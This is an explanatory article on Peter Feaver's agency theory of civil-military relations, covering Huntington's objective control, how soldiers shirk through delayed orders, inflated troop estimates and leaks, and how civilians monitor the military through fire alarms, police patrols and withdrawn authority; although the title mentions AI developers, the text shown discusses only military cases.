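# Agency Theory of Civil-Military Relations: Monitoring, Shirking and Punishment, and Its Use for Overseeing AI Developers

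## Why a theory of soldiers as agents was proposed

In the study of civil-military relations, agency theory is an account of how elected civilians control the armed forces in a democracy. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, developed it during the 1990s and set it out in full in *Armed Servants* (Feaver 2003). The theory treats soldiers as agents to whom civilian leaders have delegated a job. In this view, whether soldiers obey depends on how closely their goals match the civilians' and on what they expect to happen to them if they disobey. Most earlier scholars had sought to explain obedience by the professional ethic of the officer corps.

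A state needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but such an army can usually also defy the state. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, traces this problem to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates wants guardians with the temperament of a good guard dog, fierce to enemies and gentle to friends. A government that strengthens its army risks a coup, but one that restrains its army to prevent a coup risks losing the next war. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, places real countries between those extremes and, drawing on Feaver, lists dangers well short of a coup: an army can drain the country's resources, pull it into wars its people do not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests.

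"How do civilians control the military?" can mean two things, which Feaver separates on the opening page of his book. One is why people with guns submit to people without them. The other is how civilians, in a country where they are already supreme, get the military policy they want from day to day. Feaver's theory addresses the second question and leaves the prevention of coups aside.

The American record suggests that a country with no fear of a coup can still have trouble controlling its military. Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, notes that the United States has seen no significant coup attempt since the Newburgh Conspiracy of 1783, when discontented officers of the Continental Army talked of defying Congress. Yet Feaver and Richard Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that almost every secretary of defense since the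 office began in the 1940s has arrived believing that the military had gained too much influence under the last one. Generals in a mature democracy can get their way without force because they have public prestige and expertise that civilians lack. Feaver and Kohn hold that civilians "have a right to be wrong" and should prevail whether or not they know better, because voters choose them and do not choose generals.

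### Huntington's bargain

For decades the standard answer came from Samuel Huntington, a political scientist who was also one of Feaver's dissertation mentors. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington proposed a bargain that he called objective control. Civilians decide whether to fight, whom to fight and what to spend, and they leave officers to decide how to fight. In return, the officer corps stays out of politics and obeys any legitimate government. The bargain depends on the officers' professionalism, by which Huntington meant specialized expertise, a corporate identity and a responsibility to society. He thought that autonomy made officers more professional and so more obedient. He hoped objective control would make an army politically weak but strong in battle, so that a country would not have to choose between risking a coup and risking defeat. He used the term subjective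 control for the opposite arrangement, in which civilians interfere in military matters, and he expected it to lead to failure on the battlefield.

Huntington added a forecast to this prescription. As Owens recounts in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, Huntington explained American military policy by the external threat, the constitution and the country's prevailing ideology, a liberalism suspicious of armies. He argued that only the threat had changed in the relevant respects. Liberal America cut its forces almost to nothing when the threat was low. When it was high, the country built large forces but remade them in its own liberal image, and they lost their distinctively military character. Huntington thought this could work for the few years of a world war but not through a long contest with the Soviet Union. He concluded in 1957 that the United States would have to move its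 basic values from liberalism to conservatism to be secure. This prediction is unusually bold and testable for a theory of its kind, and Feaver built two chapters of *Armed Servants* around the puzzle it left.

Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, shows how much Huntington's idea of objective control owed to its time, though it can look like common sense, particularly to officers. In an old quarrel within the US Army, Huntington sided with the followers of Emory Upton, who wanted a standing professional force with authority over its own operations, on the Prussian model. The followers of John McAuley Palmer wanted citizen-soldiers closely tied to society. Huntington also wrote when sociologists saw professions as bodies that put the client's interest first, a generous view that scholars had grown more wary of by the 1970s. Huntington's book provoked enormous controversy when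 it came out, but it became the core of what American officers learn about their relations with civilians. Brooks quotes a former commandant of the Army War College as saying that soldiers grow up on it from their time as junior lieutenants.

Civilians in government mostly have not read it, and they behave as if they were entitled to move the boundary between military and political matters. Feaver and Kohn describe the result as something like a marriage in which each partner has a different idea of the other's role. When a civilian official asks about tactics, an officer considers it meddling, while the official considers it oversight. Objective control offers little help here because it presupposes an agreed boundary, and the two sides often disagree about where the boundary lies.

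The main rival school followed the sociologist Morris Janowitz, whose *The Professional Soldier* (1960) rejected Huntington's separation of military and civilian values. Janowitz thought that war and peace were becoming harder to tell apart and that armies were becoming more like constabularies, so officers would have to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served. Yet both schools held that officers submit voluntarily, as professionals, whether because civilians respect their autonomy, as Huntington argued, or because they share civilian values, as Janowitz did.

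Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, criticized this shared reliance on professionalism because it explains obedience by a quality already defined as obedience. Huntington, for example, wrote that a highly professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian ..." with legitimate authority. If that is what "professional" means, then the claim that officers obey because they are professional is circular. No case could count against the theory, because any officer who defied the president would be classed as unprofessional.

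*Agency Theory*, an article that assesses Feaver's model for use in Africa's new democracies, describes the circularity in Huntington's theory and suggests a way around it. Huntington's officers get a nearly free hand in their own field in return for their obedience, so they could be said to obey because the exchange is worth their while. That explanation is no longer empty, but it is also no longer really about professionalism. An exchange can break down when one party would do better by cheating, so the theory needs to explain how civilians would detect cheating by officers and what they would do about it. Huntington said little about either. The article notes that this version of his theory comes close to Feaver's.

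### The principal and the agent

Feaver borrowed the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task and has the right to direct it, and an agent carries it out. The framework applies to employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and voters and politicians. When a driver takes a rattling car to a garage, for example, the driver is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The mechanic knows far more than the driver about what is wrong with the car, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry.

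This gap in knowledge hurts the driver in two ways. The first, adverse selection, occurs before the repair, when the driver chooses a garage. Every garage advertises honest and skilled work, and each knows far more about its own honesty and skill than a stranger can, so the driver may well pick a bad one. The second, moral hazard, is the agent's freedom to act against the principal's wishes because the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Once the driver has handed over the keys, the mechanic can recommend a new gearbox where tightening a bolt would do, and the driver, who cannot watch the work or judge it, will probably pay.

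Adverse selection and moral hazard also arise in armies. Civilians cannot choose between rival armies, so adverse selection arises when they decide which officers to promote to the top. Feaver thinks it at least plausible that the temperament that wins battles also makes for a difficult subordinate, in which case the best general may not be the most obedient one. Moral hazard is most severe when generals advise civilians on what an operation would require, because the generals also carry it out. A general who dislikes a proposed mission can overstate the threat or the number of troops needed, much as a mechanic can overstate the repairs a car needs, and a civilian without military experience will struggle to tell an inflated estimate from a cautious one.

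In other respects, soldiers are unusual agents. Unlike a mechanic, who does not care where the driver goes after the repair, officers care very much about the policy they serve, since they and their troops may die for it. Their readiness to die also gives them a moral standing that few employees can claim against an employer. A president who overrules a general on a question of war has the legal authority to do so, but may still appear to have less moral standing than the general.

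Scholars who use the framework disagree about the remedy for moral hazard. Some recommend monitoring the agent more closely. Others consider monitoring wasteful and prefer to find or shape agents who want what the principal wants. Feaver draws on both approaches, which lets him keep much of what Huntington and Janowitz valued. In his account, an officer's sense of honor still matters, but as one influence on what officers want. A strong ethic of subordination narrows the preference gap, the difference between what the principal wants and what the agent would choose if left alone. It does not guarantee obedience when officers have other reasons to disobey.

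Feaver's own addition concerns punishment. Economists had generally assumed that a principal who catches an agent cheating will automatically punish the agent. This assumption does little harm when the agent is a garage, because the driver can refuse to pay or take the car elsewhere. But a government has no other army to turn to, and disciplining a popular general can seriously hurt a president politically. Feaver therefore treated the likelihood of punishment as a separate variable from the likelihood of getting caught. This is the largest difference between his model and the economists' versions, which are also commonly called "agency theory".

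### From the 1996 article to *Armed Servants*

The theory took about a decade to assemble. Feaver had used the existing ideas in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, and found them unsatisfactory. In 1993 and 1994 he worked on the staff of the National Security Council, where he saw up close how bad relations were between the Clinton White House and the military. Uniformed officers were unusually open in disparaging the president, and commentators spoke of a crisis. The 1996 article responded to that debate. It restated the basic problem, criticized both established schools and listed criteria that a new theory should meet, but did not yet propose one.

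Feaver proposed the agency model in 1998 in an article called "Crisis as Shirking", which presented it as a simple game between civilians and the military. He uses "shirking" to mean soldiers pursuing their own preferences instead of the civilians', which includes much more than idleness. The article argued that the friction of the Clinton years was what one should expect when civilians monitor intrusively and the military shirks anyway. Feaver's book *Armed Servants* expanded this article and an earlier one, presenting the theory both informally and as a formal model and applying it to the Cold War and the decade after it. He had conceived and largely written the book before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Welch (2005), in a review also titled *Armed Servants*, credited him with fundamentally reconsidering his field's dominant framework, which few scholars manage to do.

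The theory's central claim is that civilians decide how closely to monitor the military based on how much they expect it to obey. The military, in turn, decides whether to obey based on how much its preferences differ from the civilians', how likely it thinks they are to detect shirking, and how likely it thinks they are to punish it.

Feaver describes the relationship as strategic because each side is guessing about the other. An army's obedience can therefore change, since the same officers, with the same training and code of honor, may obey one president closely and stall under the next if they expect different consequences. Huntington's theory has trouble explaining such a change unless the officers' professionalism also rose or fell.

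Feaver limits the theory to countries where the military already accepts that it is the civilians' agent and that they have the right to punish it. The limit follows from the model's reliance on punishment, because civilians can punish armed people only if those people are willing to be punished. A president, for example, can dismiss a general only if the general agrees to go and the troops do not object. Feaver finds this willingness in the United States and other advanced democracies but does not assume it elsewhere. *Agency Theory* disputes the restriction.

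This concedes more to Huntington than it may first appear. The belief that soldiers ought to submit to civilians is central to Huntington's explanation, and Feaver's theory requires it before the calculations about detection and punishment can begin. The theory can explain why a general who accepts civilian authority might still leak a document or pad an estimate, but not where that acceptance came from or what would weaken it. Feaver has since moved somewhat in this direction. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judged that he had been right enough in theory in the 1996 article "but perhaps not in practice". He wrote that thirty years of American experience had shown the importance of norms, and how heavily one of them, the civilians' right to be wrong, weighs on the professionalism of the officers who have to honor it.

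## What counts as working and as shirking

In Feaver's theory, working means doing diligently what the principal wants, in the way the principal wants it done. Shirking therefore covers more than laziness. A general who works eighteen-hour days may be shirking if he spends them on his own preferences instead of the civilians'. Few senior officers are idle, so a civilian leader has more reason to worry about a general who puts great energy into a weapons program or a lobbying campaign that no civilian asked for.

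The definition of working and shirking doesn't depend on whether the policy is good. An officer given a disastrous order is working if he carries it out well and shirking if he quietly obstructs it. Many objections to the theory start from this point. Applying the definition also requires knowing what the civilians want, which is harder to determine than what the owner of a rattling car wants from a mechanic.

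### What civilians want

Feaver divides what civilians want from the military into functional goals, which concern protection from enemies, and relational goals, which concern political control of the military. *Agency Theory* reproduces his list. The functional goals are that the military does what civilians asked, in the way they asked if they expressed a view, that it does so to the fullest extent of its duty, and that it is competent by some reasonable standard.

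Suppose a president orders the air force to destroy a weapons factory at night, when the workers have gone home. A commander who destroys it at noon has ignored the instruction about how to do it. One who sends too few aircraft, to save the rest for a campaign he prefers, has held back effort. A crew that tries its best but hits the wrong building has failed for lack of competence. This last failure fits the definition of shirking awkwardly, because the crew was not pursuing any preference of its own. It fits better if the air force had neglected night training because its leaders found other missions more interesting.

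The relational goals are about who decides, and an army could win every war without meeting any of them. Civilians want to make the key decisions in substance and not just in name. If a staff offers the president three plans and two are absurd, the president will pick the third, but the staff has made the decision. Civilians also want to choose which decisions to leave to officers. Finally, they want the military to avoid behavior that weakens civilian supremacy in the long run, even when it is carrying out its orders.

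Feaver departs most sharply from Huntington in holding that civilians have the right to choose which decisions are theirs. Huntington wanted to fix the boundary between political and military matters in advance. Feaver compares it to a dotted line that civilians draw, and where they draw it in one case does not bind them in the next. A president might leave bombing targets to the generals in one war and choose them personally in another. A general who withheld the target list in the second war as purely military business would be shirking, even though the same conduct had been normal in the first.

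Civilians can still use this right badly. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, cites the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who calls relations between politicians and generals an "unequal dialogue". For Cohen, how far the politician should reach into military affairs is a matter of prudence, not principle. On this view, a president who picks bombing targets may be foolish but does not exceed his authority.

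### What soldiers want

In Feaver's account, soldiers want three things: honor, particular policy outcomes and autonomy. Honor usually discourages shirking. On policy, soldiers prefer not to risk their lives needlessly, and they want overwhelming superiority when they do fight. Autonomy means as little civilian interference in military affairs as possible.

None of these preferences is disreputable, and civilians share the wish to keep soldiers alive. The two sides disagree about how much of one goal to give up for another. A president may want to send a small force quickly, to limit the cost or to signal restraint, while the general in command wants a large force and time to assemble it. A general who agrees with the policy can still want a free hand, so the two may also fight over who runs the war.

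A stronger sense of honor can also widen the preference gap. An officer who feels bound to obey may feel equally bound to refuse an order he finds shameful.

### The forms shirking takes

Outright disobedience is the most obvious form of shirking. Owens lists two less obvious forms that Feaver also counts, foot-dragging and press leaks meant to undercut a policy or the person responsible for it. Officers can also inflate their estimates of a mission's expense or casualties, appeal to Congress over the president's head, or arrange the forces so that some choices become impractical.

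Officers seem less troubled by the quieter forms of shirking. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports an anonymous 2020–2021 survey of 221 officers at three of the five US war colleges, which most future generals and admirals attend. The survey described lawful but morally objectionable orders from a civilian who would not listen to advice. About 35 percent of the officers supported "slow-rolling" such an order (carrying it out very slowly), while only about 15 percent were inclined to disobey it openly and then resign or wait for dismissal. Roughly two-thirds would go around the chain of command to influence the outcome. Fewer than one in five students at those colleges responded, and officers might respond differently to a real order. Even so, counting only open disobedience as shirking would miss most of the resistance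 these officers favored.

Leaks and appeals to Congress often go together. When President Clinton moved in 1993 to lift the ban on openly gay personnel, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, advised him that they strongly opposed the change. But *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) reports that the military then lobbied Congress to write the ban into law, coordinated with retired officers who could criticize the president publicly, and leaked warnings of mass resignations. Officers have also made their case to the public in person, as General Colin Powell did in opposing intervention in Bosnia.

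Appeals to Congress are harder to classify than leaks, because Congress is a principal too. In 2006 the Bush administration wanted military courts to be able to withhold classified evidence from terrorism suspects, though not from their lawyers. At congressional hearings, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Marine Corps testified that withholding evidence in this way would violate the Geneva Conventions. The White House could see this testimony as shirking, but members of Congress who had to vote on the bill could reasonably see it as officers answering a question. Sulmasy and Yoo present the episode as friction between civilians and the military. Yoo was not a neutral observer, because as a Justice Department lawyer he had helped write the administration's legal position on detainees.

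Lieutenant Colonel Alexander Vindman, a member of the National Security Council staff, faced a similar conflict when Congress subpoenaed him over the Trump administration's dealings with Ukraine. He had first raised his concerns internally, and later testified. Asked afterward what he would have done if the president had ordered him to ignore the subpoena, he told Just Security that he would have let the courts decide, because Congress and the president both oversee the military. That seems the right answer for an agent whose principals disagree, but it also means that a definition based on "what the principal wants" cannot settle such a case by itself.

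Sulmasy and Yoo also ask whether officers threaten civilian control when they arrange circumstances to limit civilian options. The usual example is the Army's reliance on reserves after Vietnam. President Johnson had fought that war largely without calling up the reserves, which spared him a public argument about mobilization. In the 1970s the Army moved much of the support needed for a long campaign, such as supply and transport units, into the reserves. According to a common account, General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff from 1972 to 1974, wanted to ensure that no later president could fight a large war without calling up part-time soldiers from their jobs across the country.

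Historians dispute whether Abrams meant to constrain presidents or simply needed reservists to fill out a larger army on a limited budget. Civilian leaders at the Pentagon had themselves adopted a policy of relying more on reserves, so either way he gave them the army they had asked for. He was working if he meant to save money but shirking on a relational goal if he meant to constrain presidents, and we can't tell his motive from the army's structure alone.

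### A general asks for 200,000 troops

Motive matters even more when an officer gives advice. Bennett (2010), in *Military Advice and Civil-Military Relations*, notes that the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 requires the military to give its civilian superiors the range of military opinion, though no law requires the civilians to listen. Telling a president that a plan will fail is therefore part of a general's job, but an honest warning and a manipulative one can be worded identically.

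Suppose a president wants to send troops to stop a civil war abroad and asks a general how many the mission needs. The general says 200,000. The president had expected about 80,000 and drops the idea. Whether the general was shirking depends on what he believed. He was candid if he believed the figure, even if it was wrong, but he was shirking if his staff had concluded that 120,000 would do and he inflated the number to kill a mission he disliked. The president can't observe what the general believed and is unlikely to see any staff papers that recorded it.

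The observer would also need to know how much risk the president was willing to accept. Suppose the staff thought that 120,000 troops would succeed seven times in ten and 200,000 nine times in ten. Either number could be an honest answer to how many troops the mission "needs". Choosing between them means deciding whether the better odds justify sending 80,000 more troops, and under Feaver's relational goals that decision belongs to the president. A general who reports only the larger number has made the decision himself, and may not have noticed, because officers prefer overwhelming superiority anyway. He can leave the decision to the president by reporting both numbers with their odds.

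It would also help to know how many troops the same general requests for missions he favors. A cautious officer will ask for a lot of troops every time. If the general asks for 200,000 for this operation but 100,000 for an equally hard one he favors, that is some evidence of padding. But two operations are seldom equally hard, and the general can usually point to a difference between them.

Events often cannot settle the question. If the president sends 100,000 troops and the mission fails, the general may have been right about the number, or he may have carried out the mission half-heartedly. If the president calls off the mission, nobody learns how many troops it needed. An inflated estimate that stops a mission therefore also prevents the best evidence against it from emerging, which is probably part of its appeal. The argument over General Eric Shinseki's estimate for occupying Iraq is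 unusual because the occupation went ahead.

Some conduct makes candor easier to recognize. In his 2015 essay, Feaver endorses several suggestions by James Golby, a scholar of military advice. Golby thinks officers owe civilians a range of options, probably wider than the military would like to carry out, and should rule out what cannot be done. Feaver adds that civilians have a duty to hear unwelcome advice and not misrepresent it in public. Bennett writes, however, that the George W. Bush administration expected military advice before the Iraq war but worked to change it when it was unwelcome. A general who lowers a figure of 200,000 to 100,000 because the president plainly wants a low number is withholding what the president needs to know. Feaver offers no rule for generals in that position and expects the answers to be pragmatic.

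### "The right to be wrong"

Feaver thinks officers may argue against a policy before the president decides, strenuously if necessary, but should then carry out the decision faithfully. *Agency Theory* reproduces a passage in which he prefers even "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking". Early in the Second World War, for example, President Roosevelt's military advisers wanted to attack the European mainland at the first opportunity, and he overruled them. According to Bennett, Roosevelt kept their respect because he was willing to listen.

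The principle rests on delegation. As Blankshain explains in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Medicine also lets the less expert party decide, since a surgeon may not perform an operation the patient refuses, even if the surgeon thinks it necessary. The comparison is imperfect because a patient's bad choice mostly harms the patient, while a president's can kill many other people.

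The right covers unwise orders and, on the strictest view, immoral ones, but not illegal ones, so obeying can be very hard on an officer with a conscience. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) retells Huntington's story of a German officer in the Second World War who believed that his government was wrong and that his professional ethic required him to obey it. Unable to live with either obeying or disobeying, he walked into Polish machine-gun fire.

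James Burk, a sociologist, thinks that officers should have somewhat more room than this. Feaver groups him with Donald Snider and James Dubik, who argue that resigning in protest might be right in a limited range of cases. Burk argues that it makes little sense to hold professionals responsible for what they do if they may never use their own moral judgment. *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) goes further and argues that senior officers always retain the moral agency to dissent, even by resigning, because their profession also holds a trust from the American people.

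Many officers would apparently make the zone larger still. In the war-college survey, just over 87 percent agreed that a senior officer could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order that was "immoral or unwise" and still be loyal to a higher good. This wording covers both immoral orders and unwise ones, so an officer who would refuse to target a terrorist's children and one who would refuse to fight a war he thought unwinnable could both agree with it. Only the first refusal clearly falls within a zone of moral discretion.

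Feaver could reply that somebody has to decide which cases belong in the zone, and if officers decide, they can make it as large as they want. Golby found no plausible real case that met the criteria Snider and Dubik had set, and concluded that the zone may exist in theory but not in practice. He also worried that a president who thinks his generals may resign in protest will trust them less and probably consult them less, and may choose them for their loyalty. The historian Richard Kohn objects that a general who resigns in protest has gone from advising on policy to trying to make it. Even a quiet resignation can have this effect, since the reasons a senior officer leaves rarely stay secret for long.

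*Breaking Ranks*, an article on dissent in the military profession, describes the traditional position as allowing dissent only in the most exceptional circumstances and only on purely military matters. Critics of this position argue that the ordinary checks on a president can be too slow. In their view, voters, Congress and the courts could not have stopped the American occupation authority from disbanding Iraq's security forces in May 2003, but generals might have. Feaver has replied that democracies do not give soldiers the job of making sure that civilians do theirs. This seems right as a general rule, because even the generals most confident that they are preventing a calamity will sometimes be wrong, but following it may allow some calamities that generals could have prevented.

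Agency theory focuses on agents who escape the principal's control, but Maurer raises a more troubling case, in which a president might order troops to use force at home in a way that is lawful on its face but threatens the public's constitutional rights. Maurer compares senior officers to a company's lawyer, who serves the company rather than the executive giving instructions, and must protect it if that executive breaks the law in a way likely to harm it badly. Similarly, a general serves the office of the president rather than its occupant. But a lawyer can often withdraw from a case, while a general who refuses an apparently lawful order risks criminal prosecution. Maurer therefore wants Congress to write a narrow safe harbor into law. Feaver could accept this more easily than Burk's zone, because elected civilians would set the limits of the safe harbor.

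*#Reviewing On Obedience* (2020), published in The Strategy Bridge, interprets the philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin's book on obedience as an implied critique of Feaver's sharp division between kinds of obedience. Kaurin treats obedience as a virtue that depends on professional values and a society's idea of the common good. On this view, an officer who deliberately delays an order to torture prisoners has done something morally different from one who deliberately delays a budget cut. Feaver's terms class both as shirking. That suits a theory meant to predict when civilians get their way, but it makes "shirking" a poor term for moral condemnation.

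### Four services and one vague order

An officer deciding whether to obey also has to know what the order means, and presidents often leave that unclear. In *Principled Agents*, Jeffrey Donnithorne argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each interpret ambiguous policy through their own culture. He calls the services principled agents because they act on settled beliefs about their purpose.

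Suppose a president tells the Pentagon to reassure a threatened ally cheaply and without provoking a war. The Navy might send ships to wait offshore, the Army might send soldiers to train with the ally's troops, and the Air Force might fly in a squadron of bombers. Each service could honestly say it had obeyed, even though it had chosen something it already liked doing.

If the admirals knew that the president wanted soldiers on the ground and sent ships anyway, Feaver's model fits the case well. They had their own preference, and the vague order gave them an excuse. But if they sincerely thought the president wanted ships, the threat of punishment would do little good, because they believed they were already working. A clearer order would help more. Civilians who confuse the two cases may punish officers for misunderstanding an order, or keep rewriting orders that the officers understood.

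Donnithorne also looks at the bargaining after a service advises on a policy and before it carries the policy out. A service that loses the argument over a decision may still get vague wording into the order and use it later. He illustrates his framework with two historical vignettes, which can show how such behavior works but not how common it is.

His approach partly answers one of Maurer's criticisms, that Feaver's model lumps many people together as "the military" and so ignores their personal motives and relationships. Four agents are still a simplification, but unlike a single agent, they can give a president a second opinion. Bennett concludes that civilians are more likely to heed military advice when the services disagree enough to offer real alternatives, though not so much that they seem incoherent.

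## How civilians monitor soldiers and what it costs

Officers who pad estimates or delay orders rarely say so, so civilians need ways to find out what the military is doing and to discourage shirking. *Agency Theory* sets out six methods that Feaver describes: limits on delegation, autonomy offered as a reward, the selection of officers, fire alarms, police patrols, and the withdrawal of authority already delegated. Feaver counts all six as monitoring, although some give civilians no new information and work by changing what officers can do or have reason to do. The methods also differ in intrusiveness, since audits and detailed orders intrude on the military's work, while the careful choice of a commander leaves it largely alone.

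### Limits and rewards

Civilians can delegate less by writing the strategy themselves, directing how the services equip their troops, or setting rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force. According to Sulmasy and Yoo, civilians even picked bombing targets in the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo.

Congress imposed a different kind of limit in a dispute over the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) recounts how the Air Force, facing budget cuts in 2013, proposed to retire the whole fleet, which it estimated would save $4.2 billion through fiscal year 2019. President Obama agreed, but Congress prohibited the retirement by law and was still restricting it eight years later. A ban like this makes open defiance easy to spot, since anyone can count the aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the Air Force needed the savings as badly as it said or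 how well it maintains aircraft it wanted to retire. Congress also had motives other than oversight, since leaders of the relevant Senate committees came from states with A-10 units.

Harnly borrows four tests from Donnithorne to judge how much freedom a policy leaves a military service: how specific it is, how soon it takes effect, how long it lasts and how easily civilians can enforce it. The A-10 ban was strict on all four.

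Writers who summarize Feaver disagree about how intrusive limits on delegation are. *Agency Theory* treats police patrols as significantly more intrusive than such limits. Sulmasy and Yoo, drawing on the same pages of *Armed Servants*, warn that civilians who settle battle plans, tactics and logistics in detail would handcuff the military. Both descriptions can be right, because some limits are tighter than others. A ban on one kind of target barely affects a commander's work, but a president who approves every target takes over part of it.

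Autonomy can also serve as a reward. A company can share its profits with its managers so that they gain when it does. An army makes no profit, but its officers value autonomy, so civilians can offer to check on them less if they obey. Huntington's bargain rested on the same exchange. Officers had this kind of autonomy in the 1991 Gulf War, when President George H. W. Bush left most of the targeting to his commanders, whereas President Johnson had chosen many of the targets in North Vietnam himself.

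Civilians give this reward by monitoring less closely, so if it fails to secure obedience, they may not find out for some time. Officers don't always want it, either. Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, a longer study of the A-10 and two other disputes, found a case in which the Air Force preferred less autonomy in carrying out a policy. A precise order can help a service that expects criticism, perhaps because it makes clear who chose the policy.

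### Choosing the officers

Civilians can address adverse selection directly through their choice of senior officers. Presidents choose the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Senate must confirm promotions to the senior ranks. President Kennedy, for example, made Maxwell Taylor chairman in 1962. Taylor had already published a book attacking the previous administration's reliance on nuclear retaliation, and Kennedy also wanted a more flexible strategy. A president can learn a good deal about what officers want from their records and writings, and a well-chosen officer needs less monitoring.

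But ambitious officers know what a new administration hopes to hear, and few have published a book that commits them to a view. Civilians also choose from a pool that the services have formed through years of promotions, so an officer whose specialty the service undervalues may never rise high enough for a president to consider. A general who suits one president may still be in command when the next president arrives with different goals.

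### Fire alarms and police patrols

The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" come from a 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz about Congress and government agencies in general. Other scholars had complained that Congress neglected oversight, citing how little time it spent inspecting agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had chosen a kind of oversight that took less time and effort. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations and hoping to deter others. In a fire alarm system, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when somebody does.

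Alarms take less effort from legislators than patrols do. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time examining conduct that turns out to be fine, while an alarm directs them to a problem somebody has already found. The people who raise the alarm also do much of the work of finding the problem. Another attraction for legislators is that they can take credit for fixing something voters care about.

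The savings depend on someone knowing about the misconduct, objecting to it and being able to report it without too much risk to themselves. In the armed forces this is often in doubt. Much of what soldiers do is secret or happens far from home, and the people it harms are often foreigners who have no representative in Congress. The witnesses are mostly other soldiers, whose careers depend on the superiors they would be accusing.

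The My Lai massacre shows why it matters who receives an alarm. In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese civilians there. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, reported the killings the same day, but his superiors had reasons to bury the report and covered them up. A year later Ronald Ridenhour, a former draftee who had heard about the massacre from soldiers who were there, went outside the chain of command and wrote to members of Congress and other officials in Washington. The Army investigated seriously only after his letter. *Agency Theory* lists draftees among the groups that can act as fire alarms, along with the press, think tanks and rival services. A draftee who plans to leave the army anyway has less to lose by speaking up, so the United States probably lost a useful alarm when it ended the draft in 1973.

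Alarms can also be false or selective. An Air Force general who warns Congress that the Navy's new ship is vulnerable may be right, but the Air Force competes with the Navy for money. Civilians get information from rivalry between the services that they would otherwise struggle to get, though they have to discount it for self-interest. They get much less when all the services want the same thing, as in the 1993 dispute over whether openly gay people could serve.

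Police patrols, such as audits, mandatory reports and investigative hearings, can find problems that nobody has much reason to report. In July 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon managed its work in space. As Harnly describes it, the auditors found that space specialists were promoted at lower rates than others, and that each service gave space lower priority than its favorite equipment: aircraft in the Air Force, ships in the Navy, and tanks in the Army. No scandal would have revealed these problems, because the space officers, who had the clearest grievance, relied on those same services for promotion.

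Police-patrol monitoring, such as audits, finds what leaves a record, such as promotion rates and budgets, but a general's reasons for requesting 200,000 troops may not be recorded. Auditors also examine only a sample, and officers who know what is counted can focus on that and neglect the rest.

### Taking authority back

Civilians can also withdraw authority they have already delegated. *Agency Theory* ranks this as the most intrusive of the six methods. It distinguishes complete withdrawal, where civilians give a task to another arm of the state, from partial withdrawal, where they do more of the task themselves.

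The creation of the Space Force in 2019 comes close to a complete withdrawal. The Air Force wanted to keep its space operations, and at first most of Congress agreed. President Trump announced in 2018 that he wanted a separate service, set up a unified command for space under his own authority, and in February 2019 directed the Pentagon to draft a plan. Congress passed the law that December, and the Space Force took over many of the Air Force's tasks. The new service stayed within the Department of the Air Force, which limited the loss. The law was also vague about how to build the service, and many of its deadlines were years away. Harnly concludes that the Air Force lost the decision but gained considerable freedom in carrying it out.

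When civilians withdraw authority from an agent, they end its opportunity to shirk but do not learn what it had been doing. They also have a new agent to monitor. Officers in a space service, for example, will probably care more about space than fighter pilots did, but they may have their own reasons to exaggerate threats in orbit.

### What monitoring costs

The most visible cost of monitoring is staff. Sulmasy and Yoo put the active-duty military in the mid-2000s at about 1.4 million people and the Department of Defense's civilian workforce at 653,000, by far the largest of any federal department. Most of those civilians run bases, payrolls and supply depots rather than monitor generals. Monitors also need military expertise, which is scarce outside the armed forces. *How Do We Watch the Watchers?* (Alves Pimenta, 2023) cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that civilians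 who want to change military doctrine usually get their ideas from officers because they lack the expertise themselves.

Civilian experts can help monitor the military, but they are agents too. Feaver treats the Pentagon's civilians as an extension of the principal. Alves Pimenta, who compares the defense ministries of Brazil, France and the United States, treats ministry civilians as a second agent that can cooperate or compete with the military. He finds a risk of biased policy in Brazil's ministry, where officers dominate and civilians have little independence. A government that saves money on civilian staff may therefore end up relying on officers for the information it needs to monitor them.

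Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson 2017) argues that when several bodies watch the same intelligence agency, each is tempted to neglect the job, and the agency can appeal to whichever is friendliest. Congressional committees have a related difficulty with military operations that cross committee jurisdictions. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway 2021) proposes joint briefings and clearer rules that would let members share classified information with one another. These changes would make better use of existing overseers, which may cost less than creating new ones.

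Monitoring also takes time. Major Sean Zehtab, writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, notes that a single cyber operation can require intelligence oversight, reports to Congress and the agreement of other agencies, in addition to ordinary operational approval. An opening in an enemy's network may close before this process is finished. Zehtab also thinks these layers deter violations poorly, because the senior overseers are far removed from operations, while field commanders make important decisions without the resources or expertise to protect Americans' civil liberties.

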